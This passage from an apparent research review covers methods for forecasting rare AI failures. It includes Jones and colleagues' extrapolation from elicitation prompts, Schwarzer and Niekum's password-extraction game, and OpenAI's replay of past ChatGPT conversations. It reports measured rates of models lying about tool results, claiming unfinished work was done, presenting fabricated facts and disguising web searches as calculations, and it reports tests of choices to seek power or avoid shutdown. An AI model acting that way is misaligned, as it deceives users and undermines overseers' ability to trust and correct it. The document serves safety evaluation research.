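In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, usually for one specific harmful answer.

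They compared the line with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts and extends it to rarer ones. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal fit to all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
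| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Most forecasts of the highest probability were closer than that, with 72% within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are usually worse for safety than overestimates.

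Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the straight-line fit's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal fit's error only fell from 2.4 to 2.3. A larger test describes ordinary prompts more precisely, but that does little to improve the log-normal forecast if the riskiest prompts don't follow the same curve.

Jones and colleagues describe the log-normal method as extrapolating from average behaviour. The method uses the mean and spread of scores that measure the failure itself, yet its forecasts were still usually too low. Average pretraining loss contains much less relevant information, so loss alone probably could not forecast the worst prompt.

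However, the comparison extrapolates from some prompts to others within one model. A loss-based forecast would extrapolate from some models to others, so the comparison does not test loss directly. Part of the log-normal error may also come from assuming a bell curve, and a curve with a better shape might predict well even when fitted to every prompt.

### Whole answers and misaligned choices

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword, instead of scoring one specific answer. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

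Sampling whole answers takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to get the forecast's inputs with less. Parulekar and Liu suggest using estimates from their multilevel method as inputs.

The researchers also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give an assistant, for various jobs and personalities. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had pushed the probability of the misaligned choice above 50%, the line's average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined answers over sets of ten questions. Errors measured in orders of magnitude tend to be small when a model has only two options, because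 the probabilities are seldom tiny.

### When the test misses a rare group of prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed why these forecasts go wrong. One cause is that the ten highest scores in a small test vary by chance from sample to sample, which usually makes a forecast based on ten scores too high. If the line in the example described the true risks exactly, forecasts from tests of 1,000 prompts would put the highest failure rate among 100,000 prompts at about one in 17, when the true rate would be about one in 40. (Both figures are averages on the score scale.) This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

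The forecast can also be wrong if the true curve bends. It is too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line as the number of prompts grows, and too high if they level off.

The most dangerous error comes from a rare group of prompts that the test leaves out. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, but 100,000 prompts should contain about ten. If the test misses them, the line describes only the other prompts, and it could forecast that the model fails one time in 60 on the worst prompt when the true rate is one in two.

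Model B from the earlier example is an extreme case because it never fails on most prompts. Those prompts have an elicitation probability of zero and a score of minus infinity. If a test included none of the model's few weak prompts, the developer would have no finite scores to extrapolate from.

Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates on real prompts too. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others.

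### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, because a test without the rare prompts has too little information to predict them. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error.

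A model could also become easy to forecast by failing on everything. To discourage this, the method uses a prompt's score to update the weights only when that would lower the score.

The main language experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had a secret password in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. Most test prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but a few contained strings optimised to make the model leak it. The researchers made these strings rare enough that the small test set would usually miss them.

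Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell roughly eightfold. Training the model directly to lower its risk and correcting the forecast afterwards each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. The new method lowered the worst-case risk about as much as direct training, but changed the model's first-token probabilities on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much, measured by KL divergence. This is further evidence that a model's worst-case risk can change substantially while its ordinary predictions change little.

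The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid traps, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as direct training for reward did. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. The largest language model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters. The training data for the password game also included optimised strings, so a developer would need some examples of the rare group before the method could help with it.

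### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. Invented prompts seldom do, but a company with a popular chatbot can take its prompts from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
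2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use a judge to label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the replies for new kinds.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. The sample included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts, file attachments and API use.

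For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the real rates. It had registered a first set before release, then replaced that set after release with forecasts from an improved simulation. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations.

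### How close the simulated rates came

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, did so in 7 (54%). The gap was smaller across all 27 changes in these categories, where the simulation was right in 20 and the usual test in 16.

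Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and category. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The correlation makes the forecasts look more useful than they were, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. In the study's formal comparison for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 but in only 3 of the other 9, and a developer does not know before release which rates will change that much.

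The table shows seven categories in which GPT-5.4 could mislead its user. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts as true after reasoning that they were not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
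| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming personal experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Using a web search as a calculator while presenting it as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the clearest success, since the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new level to within 5%. The simulation also predicted that the rate of false facts would halve, but it rose. This category, called "fabricated facts" in the study, includes only cases where the model's reasoning indicates that the information is false, so an invented birthday that the model had no reason to doubt would not count.

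The largest error was for the fake searches, or "calculator hacking", which were 21 times as common as forecast. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been much closer. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' past messages, the simulated rate was still wrong, so most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

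Some of the agreement between forecast and observed rates may also come from using the same judge to label both. If the judge wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 replies in both sets, the forecast can look accurate even when neither rate reflects real failures.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing, and an unreleased model could do damage if run on live systems. OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools. Without extra information for the imitating model, a model used to pick out the real transcript chose the wrong one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

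### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could replace them. Five OpenAI models each wrote new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The researchers compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in recent ChatGPT traffic.

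The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. In the main study, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons.

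For behaviours related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work was done, the average prediction error was about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Since nearly all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large misses probably account for most of that difference. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and few of them resemble the way people now use models with tools.

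Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the judge couldn't read it either, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### What the forecasts hold fixed and how rare a failure can be

The line forecast assumes that the model and the mix of prompts stay the same while the number of prompts grows. An attacker who adapts to the model changes the mix, and so do users who find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, which they argue is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But a billion prompts can include many rare groups of prompts that a sample of 1,000 would miss.

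The simulation runs the new model on old conversations, which include the old model's replies. It generates only one new reply, so it misses any effect that builds up as a user reacts to the new model over several messages. Williams and colleagues warn that a major change in a model's capabilities may change what people ask of it.

The line forecast has no fixed lower limit on the failure rates it can estimate when it uses the calculated probability of a known harmful answer. The simulation does have a limit because it relies on counting failures. OpenAI gives this limit as about one failure in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, the limit with 100,000 WildChat conversations is about 3 in 100,000.

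*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also criticises the simulation for its poor resolution on very rare events. OpenAI still recommends red teaming for these events, and Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately sample riskier conversations and correct for the resulting bias.

### Why these results do not support forecasts from loss

Neither study compared its forecasts with ones based on pretraining loss. Measuring a finished model's replies captures the effects of post-training, the system prompt and the tools, all of which can change failure rates without changing pretraining loss. A simulation could therefore be accurate even if loss were unrelated to misbehaviour.

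The real rates of four kinds of disallowed content, per 100,000 replies, also changed in ways that would be hard to predict from a single number.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

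The rate of hateful content rose, fell and rose again across releases, while the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell, rose and fell again. Williams and colleagues do not report the models' pretraining losses. If loss never rose from one release to the next, neither pattern fits a rule in which the rate only rises or only falls as loss falls.

Rates also varied over the months a single model was in use, often by more than they did between successive models. The model's pretraining loss was fixed before release, so it could not have caused that variation. Changes in what users asked and in the system prompt are more likely causes.

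A direct test would be to forecast each category's rate from loss and score the forecasts against the same real rates used to score the simulation. Four models are too few for this, because each category's curve could be fitted to at most three earlier models before predicting the fourth.
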